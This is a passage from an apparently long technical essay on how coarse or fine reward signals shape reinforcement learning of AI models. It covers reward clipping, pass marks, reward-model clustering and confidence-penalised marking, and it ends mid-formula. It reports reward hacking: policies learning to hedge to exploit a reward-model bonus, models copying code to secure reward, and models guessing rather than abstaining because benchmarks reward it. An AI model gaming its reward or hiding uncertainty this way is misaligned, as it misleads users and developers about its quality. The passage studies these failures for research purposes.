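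This makes some distortion unavoidable, but it may be small. Suppose there are two equally important dimensions ($w_1=w_2=1$), and the quality of each is twice the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first and gives it a weight of 0.5. With $\lambda=0.5$, the agent puts 69 percent of its effort into the first dimension instead of the ideal 50 percent, and total quality is 2 percent below the best possible. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the loss grows to 29 percent. There may be no loss if the unevaluated dimension matters so little that even an ideal agent would ignore it. The published proof does not account for this case, but the result holds if the best policy puts some effort into every dimension.

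The example also contradicts a corollary that Wang and Huang offer for predicting hacking before deployment. According to the corollary, an agent puts too little effort into an evaluated dimension if the evaluation gives it less weight than it deserves. The first dimension has a weight of 0.5 and deserves 1, yet it gets too much effort, because the other dimension has an even lower effective weight and the effort taken from it must go to the first. Whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its weight compares with those of the other dimensions.

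The fifth axiom supports a separate claim, that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Suppose each tool adds one dimension of quality, one pair of tools in ten adds another, and developers can run three checks per tool. With 10 tools there are about 15 dimensions, and the checks can cover them all. With 100 tools there are 595 dimensions and 300 checks, and with 1,000 tools the checks cover only about 6 percent of the dimensions. The share of dimensions covered does not measure their importance, so it does not follow that the loss grows without bound, which is what Wang and Huang claim. The uncovered 94 percent might matter very little, or might include an interaction that deletes a customer's data.

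As with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, finer scores would not help here, because the evaluation in this model can already measure the dimensions it covers with perfect precision.

### What choices between two answers reveal

The usual way to estimate strength of preference from many choices, which the opening section described, is called the Bradley-Terry model. If judges choose answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability $p$, the model puts the difference between the answers' qualities at

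$$r_a-r_b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If judges choose $a$ over $b$ 75 percent of the time, the model puts $a$ about 1.1 above $b$. If they also choose $b$ over $c$ 75 percent of the time, the model puts $a$ about 2.2 above $c$ and predicts that judges will choose $a$ over $c$ 90 percent of the time. Developers can check such predictions. If they hold, the judges' inconsistency makes it possible to measure how far apart the answers are.

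If every judge always prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, we can learn the order from their choices, but not whether $b$ is nearly as good as $a$ or barely better than $c$. However many of these choices we collect, we can't tell whether a policy that always gives $b$ is better or worse than one that gives $a$ half the time and $c$ the other half.

The model's scores can also reflect how visible a difference is rather than how much it matters. Suppose judges notice a spelling mistake 90 percent of the time and a factual error 20 percent of the time, and choose at random when they notice nothing. They prefer the correctly spelled answer 95 percent of the time and the factually correct one 60 percent of the time. The model then rates the spelling mistake as about seven times as serious as the factual error. Graded marks would fix the reversal, which comes from recording only choices, but not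 the error caused by the judges' inattention. If a factual error deserves a 10-point deduction and a spelling mistake a 1-point deduction, the average deductions would be 2 and 0.9 points, which is the right order but still far too small a gap.

People may also disagree about what they want. Suppose 60 of 100 judges slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 0.1 more to each of them than B, and the other 40 strongly prefer B, which is worth 1.0 more to each of them. If all of them choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the choices and the model rates it 0.41 higher. If the goal is the average benefit to the judges, B is better by

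$$0.4\times1.0-0.6\times0.1=0.34$$

Training a system to prefer A would therefore make the average judge worse off. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not reveal this, because 100 judges who all slightly preferred A, and each chose it 60 percent of the time, would produce the same overall frequency. Recording who made each choice would help to tell these cases apart, because each judge in the divided group always makes the same choice, while everyone in the uniform group sometimes switches.

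How badly the model errs depends on how consistent the judges are. B can win overall if the majority prefer A so slightly that they often choose B by accident, while the minority almost always choose B. If 60 of 100 judges prefer A and the other 40 always choose B, A wins only if those 60 choose it more than five times in six.

A slightly finer label would also be enough in this case. If judges could say "slightly better" or "much better", and developers counted these as 1 and 3, B would win by an average of 0.6. Any ratio above 1.5 gives the right answer, so the label need not measure the tenfold difference in strength accurately. But the judges must mean roughly the same thing by "much better", and they have a reason to exaggerate if they know how developers will use the labels.

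Two-way choices can measure strength of preference without a finer label if the options include gambles. Suppose a judge who prefers $a$ to $b$ to $c$ must choose between getting $b$ for certain and getting $a$ with probability one half and $c$ otherwise. If the judge chooses $b$, its value is at least halfway from $c$ to $a$, and the next gamble offers $a$ with probability three quarters. Each answer halves the range in which the value of $b$ can lie, so ten consistent answers, or ten bits, locate it to within a thousandth of the distance from $c$ to $a$.

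## Experiments that train on coarser and finer versions of a score

Training on a coarse score does not always produce a worse system than training on a fine one, even though the coarse score carries less information about the goal. Researchers can test this by training one copy of a model on the full score and another on a version without its gradations, then measuring both against the goal. Results differ between experiments, mostly because the fine score was accurate in some and unreliable in others.

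### Clipped rewards in Atari games

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and others published DQN, a program that learned to play a wide range of Atari games with a single set of training settings. It relied on the reward clipping described in the opening section, which favours frequent rewards over large ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of *Ms. Pac-Man*, where a dot is worth 10 points and a single ghost can be worth 1,600. Clipping reduces both to 1. Eating four ghosts in a row earns 3,000 points, as much as 300 dots, but after clipping it is worth only four dots.

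The points in an Atari game are exactly what the player is supposed to maximise, so the fine score has no errors. Mnih and his colleagues clipped it because the size of the rewards affects how much DQN corrects its neural network, which it trains to predict future rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that doubling the rewards quadruples the corrections to the network's lower layers, because both the prediction error and the weights that carry it back through the network double. Settings that suit *Pong*, where every reward is 1 or −1, could therefore ruin a network learning a game with rewards in the thousands.

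Their alternative, called Pop-Art, rescales the prediction targets instead of clipping the rewards. It keeps running estimates of the targets' mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and trains the network to predict $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of the target $Y$. Any change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would disturb every prediction the network has already learned, so Pop-Art adjusts the last layer to compensate. If that layer computes $wh+b$ from its input $h$, the full prediction is $\sigma(wh+b)+\mu$. When the estimates change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, Pop-Art sets

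$$w'=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}$$

and substituting these into $\sigma'(w'h+b')+\mu'$ gives the old prediction again. A ghost worth 160 dots is still worth 160 dots afterwards, because rescaling is linear and clipping is not.

Van Hasselt and colleagues report that Pop-Art made clipping unnecessary without reducing overall performance, although clipping sometimes produced qualitatively different behaviour. They call clipping a good heuristic for Atari that does not generalise to other domains.

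A later experiment separates the harm of clipping from its benefit. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained single agents to play all 57 games in a standard set, some on clipped rewards and others on the original rewards. The table gives each agent's median score across the games, on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human player.

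| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without Pop-Art, the agent that trained on the original rewards learned almost nothing. Those rewards were accurate, but games with large scores dominated the updates to the shared network. Pop-Art, which keeps a separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each game, removed nearly all of this disadvantage. It also helped the agent that trained on clipped rewards, because games differ in how often they give rewards as well as in how large those rewards are.

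Comparing the two Pop-Art agents gives the fairest estimate of the effect of clipping itself, and the one with clipped rewards did slightly better. When the agents started from positions that human players had reached, the gap was wider, at 101.5 against 93.7 percent. Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping can work when the frequency of rewards and their total are sufficiently well aligned. However, these scores are medians over 57 games, so an agent could do badly in every game that depends on a few large rewards without moving the median much, as long as most of the games don't depend on such rewards.

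### Drawing boxes with and without a pass mark

The box-drawing experiment from the opening section, in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, found a much clearer drawback. The model chose each box by picking one of 50 values for each of four coordinates, which allows 6.25 million boxes. The overlap is the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. The table shows roughly how often the graded version and the two pass-mark versions exceeded each of three levels of overlap in held-out photographs.

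| Trained on | Overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap itself | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Training on a pass mark did not reduce performance at levels up to that mark, but performance fell quickly above it. A developer who needed an overlap of 0.75, and had no use for a higher one, could have trained on that pass mark without losing anything.

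A simple identity explains the pattern. For a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the area under the curve of pass rates:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\int_0^1 P(r>\tau)\,d\tau$$

A graded reward is therefore an average of pass-or-fail rewards, one for every possible pass mark $\tau$. Training on a single pass mark directly rewards only the pass rate at that mark. The pass rates at other marks depend on chance, or on whatever precision the model picks up while learning to clear that one.

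The graded and binary runs used the same training rule under two names, so the choice of algorithm does not spoil the comparison. The graded runs used TailRL, which maximises the average of $\log P(r>\tau)$ over all pass marks $\tau$. When the reward is 0 or 1, every pass mark picks out the same successes, and TailRL becomes identical to MaxRL, the algorithm used in the binary runs.

Suppose four boxes have overlaps of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. At each level of overlap, TailRL divides the credit equally among the boxes that exceed that level. All four boxes share the credit for the first 0.2, three share the next 0.3, two share the next 0.1, and the best box gets the last 0.3. The credits add up to 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50, so the graded reward gives the best box two and a half times as much credit as the runner-up. With a pass mark of 0.55, those two boxes would get 0.5 each and the others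 nothing.

GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that compare each output with others for the same prompt, also used the overlap itself as a graded reward. They did worse with 1,024 attempts per photograph than TailRL did with 16. The advantage of a fine score therefore depends on the training algorithm too.

An experiment on making computer programs faster is a more extreme case. The reward was the speed-up over the original program, measured in a simulator to avoid timing errors, or zero if the new program failed any test. At the start, 74.4 percent of the model's programs failed, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program, which reliably earns a reward of 1. The model trained with TailRL failed tests more often but reached an average reward of 2.92. GRPO and RLOO are designed to raise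 the average reward, and by that measure copying was far from the best policy. The fine score ranked faster programs higher, but the models trained with GRPO and RLOO settled on copying because it was safe, and stopped exploring.

### Scores that separate equally good answers

Game points and overlaps measure the goal exactly. A reward model only estimates it, and small differences between its scores may reflect nothing that the designers care about. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, illustrate this with a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The tournament had several events, so many answers are equally correct. A widely used reward model called Skywork V1 gave seven answers these scores:

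| Answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

The scores of the five correct answers span 18 points. Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles together, yet their scores differ by 6.5. In one of the ten pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the incorrect answer scores higher. Tests of reward models usually count only this kind of mistake, and not gaps between equally correct answers, because they assume that one of the answers is always better.

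Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two faults separately. They assume that the answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of levels of quality, and that answers on the same level are equally good. If $g$ is the level of an answer, $r$ its score and $\epsilon$ a tolerance below which score differences count as ties, then

$$D(\epsilon)=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\epsilon \,\big|\, g(a)>g(b)\big)$$

$$S(\epsilon)=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \,\big|\, g(a)=g(b)\big)$$

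Discriminative ability, $D$, is how often the better answer gets a clearly higher score. Specificity, $S$, is how often equally good answers get nearly the same score. Oversensitivity is $1-S$.

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and no specificity at all. In the paper's basic model, a score equals the level of quality plus an error. The unit of measurement is the gap between neighbouring levels, and the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½. Scores from different levels never overlap, so with no tolerance the better answer always wins. But two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score, so specificity is zero. Raising the tolerance improves specificity and reduces discriminative ability:

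$$D(\epsilon)=1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2},\qquad S(\epsilon)=\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

The average of $D$ and $S$ is highest at a tolerance of $\epsilon=2/3$, where $D$ is 7/9, $S$ is 8/9 and their average is 5/6. If there are only two levels, a pass mark halfway between them gives every answer on the upper level a 1 and every answer on the lower level a 0, so both measures equal 1.

This ceiling of 5/6 has limited generality. The pass mark wins because someone has placed it exactly in the gap between two levels, so the goal must have levels and someone must know where they lie. A person who knows this could read the levels off the raw scores just as well. The pass mark helps the training algorithm, which lacks that knowledge and treats every difference in score as worth pursuing. If quality varied continuously, ties would almost never occur and there would be nothing for specificity to measure.

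Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse errors that follow a bell curve, so that scores from the two levels overlap. Say the gap between levels is twice the standard deviation of the errors. These are the results for a pair of answers in which one is better:

| | Raw score | Pass mark halfway between the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer ahead | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Tie | 0% | 26.7% |
| Worse answer ahead | 7.9% | 2.5% |

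The pass mark loses almost a quarter of the correct rankings and removes about two-thirds of the wrong ones. It gives two equally good answers different scores only 27 percent of the time, whereas their raw scores always differ. The paper proves that the pass mark has a higher average of $D$ and $S$ for any size of error and any tolerance smaller than the gap. But with a well-chosen tolerance, the advantage shrinks towards zero as the errors become small compared with the gap.

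### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores are too close to tell apart. Their method, reward clustering, runs the reward model four times on each answer, each time switching off a random 2 percent of the network's units. This technique is called dropout. If the score changes a lot between runs, the model is probably unsure of it. Treating each score as a bell curve with that spread, the method calculates the probability that two answers' true scores differ by less than some amount $\Delta$:

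$$P_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{v}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-m}{v}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two scores, $v=\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$ combines their spreads, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The method then merges answers into groups so that every pair within a group has a probability above a limit $p^*$. It ranks the groups and gives each answer its group's rank as the reward.

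For Skywork V1 the researchers set $\Delta$ to 10 and $p^*$ to 0.8. If every Wimbledon answer's score had a spread of 1, two answers could share a group only if their scores were within about 8.8 points of each other. The method would then form two groups, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh tied at the top and the other four tied below them. This would remove the false differences between the top three and the false lead of Sock over Farah. But Cabal, a correct answer, would tie with two wrong ones that he had outranked.

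The researchers chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ with the help of 13 handwritten prompts, for which they had labelled groups of equally good answers. These labels help explain how a score with less information can train a better model. Merging scores can't by itself add information about the goal, but the labels add some because they indicate how large a difference must be to matter.

The researchers tried the method with four reward models on a benchmark of prompts that have several correct answers. Each arrow in the table points from the raw scores to the clustered scores, and all figures are percentages.

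| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Benchmark's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

With clustering, all four models score higher on the average of discriminative ability and specificity but lower on the benchmark's own measure. Most of that measure depends on how often every correct answer outranks every wrong one, so a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer counts as a failure. Whether clustering improves a reward model therefore depends on how much ties between unequal answers should count, which this test can't determine.

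Two simpler methods help show where the gain came from. Cutting the scores at their median, so that half the answers pass, reduced discriminative ability to between 66 and 68 percent and produced a lower average than the raw scores for every reward model. A coarse score with its cut in the wrong place is therefore worse than a fine one. Averaging four scores from dropout, without merging any of them, also brought no improvement, which suggests that the gain came from the ties rather than from a steadier estimate of each score.

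### A reward model that likes hedging

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately introduced the error. They collected answers to prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format, and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words like "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained reward models on pairs of answers. In most pairs, only one answer followed the instructions, and they labelled it as the better one. In the rest, both answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and they labelled the one that hedged as better. These pairs made up 10 percent of the data in one version and 20 percent in the other.

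In both versions, policies trained on the raw scores followed instructions better at first and then got worse. With 20 percent hedging pairs, the policy learned to hedge heavily and its answers became less correct. After 112 training steps, it was filling its reply to a riddle with "possibly". A policy trained on clustered scores hedged less and settled on a sensible answer by step 64. Across three runs, policies trained on clustered scores hedged modestly but kept most of their ability to follow instructions.

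Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10 percent hedging pairs and very badly with 20 percent. Clipping also creates ties, but only among answers with very high or very low scores, so score differences due to hedging remain among the rest. If good answers reach the upper limit, clipping can remove the reward for being more correct but not the reward for hedging. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that clipping comes at the expense of the main goal once the exploitable part of the reward is large enough.

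The training algorithm may have made the hedging problem worse. All these runs used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and converts their scores into

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that sample. Imagine eight correct answers, four of which hedge and score 0.01 higher for it. The formula gives the hedged answers +1 and the others −1. Four correct and four incorrect answers whose scores differed by a full point would get exactly the same values. As a model improves, more of its samples contain only correct answers, so hedging determines a growing share of the updates. That would account for the early rise in correctness and the later fall. Clustering would put all eight answers in one group, and the update would be zero.

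The experiment shows that a fine score with a small, consistent error can do real damage, and that clustering can limit the damage. Because the researchers chose the error and its size, the experiment can't show how often reward models in use have errors of this kind.

### Training on four existing reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the four existing reward models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on 60,000 prompts, half of them maths problems or precise instructions and half from real conversations. For each reward model, they trained on raw and on clustered scores, with a weak and a strong KL penalty, and ran each combination three times. They then tested the policies on two sets of maths problems and one set of instructions, which makes 24 comparisons. Policies trained on clustered scores did better by more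 than one standard deviation in 10 of these, and the researchers count the other 14 as no different.

The results on MATH, one of the maths tests, show what this count includes. The model solved 47.2 percent of the problems before training. The table gives the average and standard deviation of three runs.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
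|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

For Skywork V2 with a strong penalty, clustering lowered the average from 51.6 to 33.4. One of the three runs collapsed, and its policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The collapse made the standard deviation so large that the result counts as no different from the raw-score result. The more a method's results vary between runs, the harder it is to show by this criterion that the method did worse. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that runs with raw scores also collapsed in this way, so clustering may not have caused it.

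Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, where it roughly doubled the results on this test. Both clustered results are still below the 47.2 percent that the model achieved before training, so clustering reduced the harm from this reward model without making it useful. With the two Skywork models, which started out better, the differences were mostly small. This fits the theory, in which the advantage of a coarse score shrinks as the fine score becomes more accurate.

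The 24 comparisons are also not fully independent, because they come from running three tests on the same trained policies, which covered only eight combinations of reward model and penalty. With ten clear wins and no clear losses, clustering still probably helped more often than it hurt in this set-up. But every run used the same base model and algorithm. Clustering also slowed training by about 15 percent.

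The choice of tests matters even more. A maths answer is right or wrong, and a precise instruction is followed or not, so many answers tie on the goal in these tests. None of the tests measured whether one essay was more insightful than another, although half of the training prompts came from ordinary conversations. Merging similar scores can do little harm on such tests. In the box-drawing experiment, by contrast, any increase in overlap was an improvement, so merging scores could only do harm.

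### Partial credit for an all-or-nothing goal

A fine score can also mislead when a program calculates it exactly. *What Broke & Why*, the practitioners' book from the opening section, describes a search agent, a language model that looks up information before answering a question. Its reward was F1, a graded measure of word overlap between the agent's answer and a reference answer. During training, the average F1 stayed at about 0.50, while the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

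F1 is $2pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference and $q$ is the share of the reference's words that the agent includes. For the reference "14 July 1789", the answer "July 1789" has $p=1$ and $q=2/3$, so it scores 0.8 despite leaving out the day. An agent that is exactly right on half its questions and scores 0 on the rest averages 0.50, the same as an agent that scores 0.50 on every question and is never exactly right. Average F1 can therefore stay the same while an agent shifts from complete answers to partly correct ones.

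Exact matching is also a flawed measure. It would reject "the 14th of July 1789", so some of the decline may reflect changes in wording rather than mistakes. The figures also don't show that training on exact matches would have worked better. If exact matches are rare at first, a pass-or-fail reward might give the agent too little to learn from. Partial credit helps with that, but here it also rewarded differences that may have had no value to the user.

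### Lost information against removed error

Making a score coarser creates ties between some outputs that used to score differently. A tie removes information about the goal if the better output used to score higher, and removes an error if the worse one did or if the two were equally good. Whether training improves depends on how much information and error the ties remove, and on how strongly training would have exploited the error.

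A small example shows how the balance can tip twice. Suppose a model can learn one of three ways of answering questions:

- Careful answers are always right and well explained, with a quality of 1.
- Terse answers are always right but poorly explained, with a quality of 0.8.
- Hedged answers have a quality of 0.8 when they are right, which is 90 percent of the time, and 0 otherwise, so their average quality is 0.72.

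The fine score equals quality plus a bonus for hedging, which is an error in the reward model. The coarse score is 1 for any answer whose fine score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The table lists the policies with the highest average score.

| Hedging bonus | Highest fine score | Resulting quality | Highest coarse score | Resulting quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Careful | 1 | Careful and terse tie | 0.8 to 1 |
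| 0.4 | Hedged | 0.72 | Careful and terse tie | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.6 | Hedged | 0.72 | All three tie | 0.72 to 1 |

With a bonus of 0.2, training on the fine score leads to careful answers, while training on the coarse score leaves it to chance whether the model explains itself well. Once the bonus exceeds 0.28, hedged answers have the highest fine score, so fully optimising it must depart from the goal. The coarse score is now safer, because the bonus is too small to lift a wrong answer over the pass mark. At 0.5, wrong but hedged answers become false passes, and all three policies get the same coarse score. Optimising the coarse score can then depart from the goal, but doesn't have to.

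The comparison changes if only correctness matters. Careful and terse answers then both have a quality of 1, and hedged answers average 0.9. A fine score equal to correctness plus the bonus ranks hedged answers first once the bonus exceeds 0.1. The coarse score matches the goal exactly for any bonus below 0.5, so coarsening removes only error. The fine score still ranks every right answer above every wrong one as long as the bonus is below 1, so a reward model can pass the usual tests perfectly and still rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one.

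Researchers cited by Viswanathan and colleagues had suggested that a good reward model needs scores that vary widely, since a model learns little from nearly equal scores. But the variance comes partly from differences between levels of quality and partly from differences within a level, and only the differences between levels give information about the goal. In the earlier example with bell-curve errors, each source accounts for half of the variance if the two levels are equally common. In the box-drawing experiment, all of the variance was informative because the overlap was both the score and the goal.

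Clipping helped in the Atari experiments because it kept the updates to a manageable size. It removed no errors, since the game points had none, and it discarded a lot of information about the size of rewards. Pop-Art also kept the updates manageable, but without making the rewards coarser. A comparison of coarse and fine rewards can therefore be misleading if the two also differ in scale.

Before choosing how coarse to make a score, a developer could ask people whether pairs of answers are equally good, then compare the score differences in equal and unequal pairs. If equally good answers often differ in score by as much as unequal ones, merging nearby scores is likely to help. But this check covers only the answers the model gives now. In the hedging experiment, the reward model's error did little harm until training had made hedged answers common.

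## Right-or-wrong marking and a model's confidence

If a question has one right answer, a mark of 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else measures correctness exactly. People who rely on a model usually want it to say what it knows with the degree of confidence that knowledge deserves, but right-or-wrong marking ignores confidence. "It was certainly 1789" and "it was probably 1789" earn the same mark, and if the date is wrong, both get 0, the same as "I don't know".

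Under right-or-wrong marking, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some answer other than an abstention earns the 1, and the list of possible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a positive chance of being right.

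For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and its best guess on each of the others is right one time in ten. If it abstains on those 400, it scores 0.60. If it guesses, it scores 0.64 and makes 360 false statements. If its knowledge is fixed, it can score above 0.60 only by guessing, which departs from the goal if users would rather hear "I don't know" than a one-in-ten guess. If it can still learn more facts, it can raise its score without guessing, so it doesn't have to depart from the goal until it has learned all the facts it can.

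Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They report the test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

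o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini's share of non-answers fell by about 62 points, but its share of right answers rose by only 6. So fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses seem to have been right, and most users would have been better off without them.

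### How benchmarks mark "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this marking is in ten benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The benchmarks came from four influential leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine of the ten mark answers, or parts of answers, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include the science exam GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. On SWE-bench, a model that reports it cannot fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

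The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that don't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies that may contain factual errors or hallucinations (plausible false statements). Even on this scale, "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

The survey supports the claim that the scores developers most often advertise reward guessing, but it cannot show how most tests work, because its ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence. One of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection that includes questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". Several of the ten are also multiple-choice exams, and picking an option at random is not what people usually mean by inventing a fact.

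### Putting a price on errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and deduct points for errors. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. To see where this deduction comes from, call it $L$. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p-(1-p)L$$

from answering, which is above 0 when $p>L/(1+L)$. Setting $L/(1+L)$ equal to $t$ gives $L=t/(1-t)$, so answering pays exactly when the model is more than $t$ sure.

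With a target of 0.75, the deduction is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). If a model is 60 percent sure, its expected score from answering is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so it should abstain. With a target of 0.5, the deduction is 1 and the same model's expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. With a target of 0, the deduction is 0, as in ordinary marking.

Examiners can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. These marks are a positive rescaling and shift of the negative-marking scheme, so they rank all policies the same way. The three-valued score matches the goal exactly if an error harms users $t/(1-t)$ times as much as a right answer helps them. But the harm varies between errors. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

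They therefore care more about stating the penalty than about choosing the right one. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold model under others. If the question includes the penalty, one model can do best under all of them by adjusting when it abstains. Examiners can then test the model under several penalties and check whether it answers when it should.

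The 2026 paper tests the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a technique for reducing hallucination. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary marking, the technique lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49 to 42 percent), so a developer watching the leaderboard would reject it. With an announced penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised every model's score (GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30).

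The technique also raised accuracy slightly when the question announced that errors carried no penalty, but for that case the researchers had the model pick the better answer, instead of abstaining, when its answers disagreed. The result shows that a developer can adapt the technique to the announced marking, not that abstaining no longer lowered accuracy.

Without the technique, announcing a penalty of 1 was enough to raise GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without it, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

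### A reward for accurate confidence

A confidence target gets a yes-or-no decision from the model. To get a graded confidence, developers can ask for a number and score it with a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected score to whoever states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, from weather forecasting. If the model states a confidence $q$, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when the answer is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

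$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q=p$.

Other reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated confidence and the result, a model that is 60 percent sure would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if it stated 0.6, but only 0.40 if it stated 1.

The Brier score works for weather forecasters because they can't choose the weather. A language model chooses the answer as well as the confidence, so it can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and incur no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the penalty with the ordinary mark. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, their reward is

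$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The mark contributes $p$ on average. Subtracting the expected penalty gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

So the model gets its highest expected score, $p^2$, by stating its true probability of being right. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it is 60 percent sure, its expected score is 0.36 when it states 0.6 and 0.20 when it claims certainty, whereas under ordinary marking it would be 0.60 either way.

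This reward still does not favour abstaining. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it earns 0, and a guess earns $p^2$, which is never less. The guess now comes with an accurate warning, but this only helps people who heed it, and Kalai and colleagues argue that withholding the answer would be better in many applications.

The reward is closely related to confidence targets. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.6, and examiners treat it as having answered at every target below 0.6 and abstained at every target above. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that averaging the marks over all targets, with any positive weights that keep the totals finite, gives a reward that encourages both honest confidence and right answers. If the weight of a target $t$ is $2(1-t)$,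 a right answer with confidence $q$ earns

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one loses

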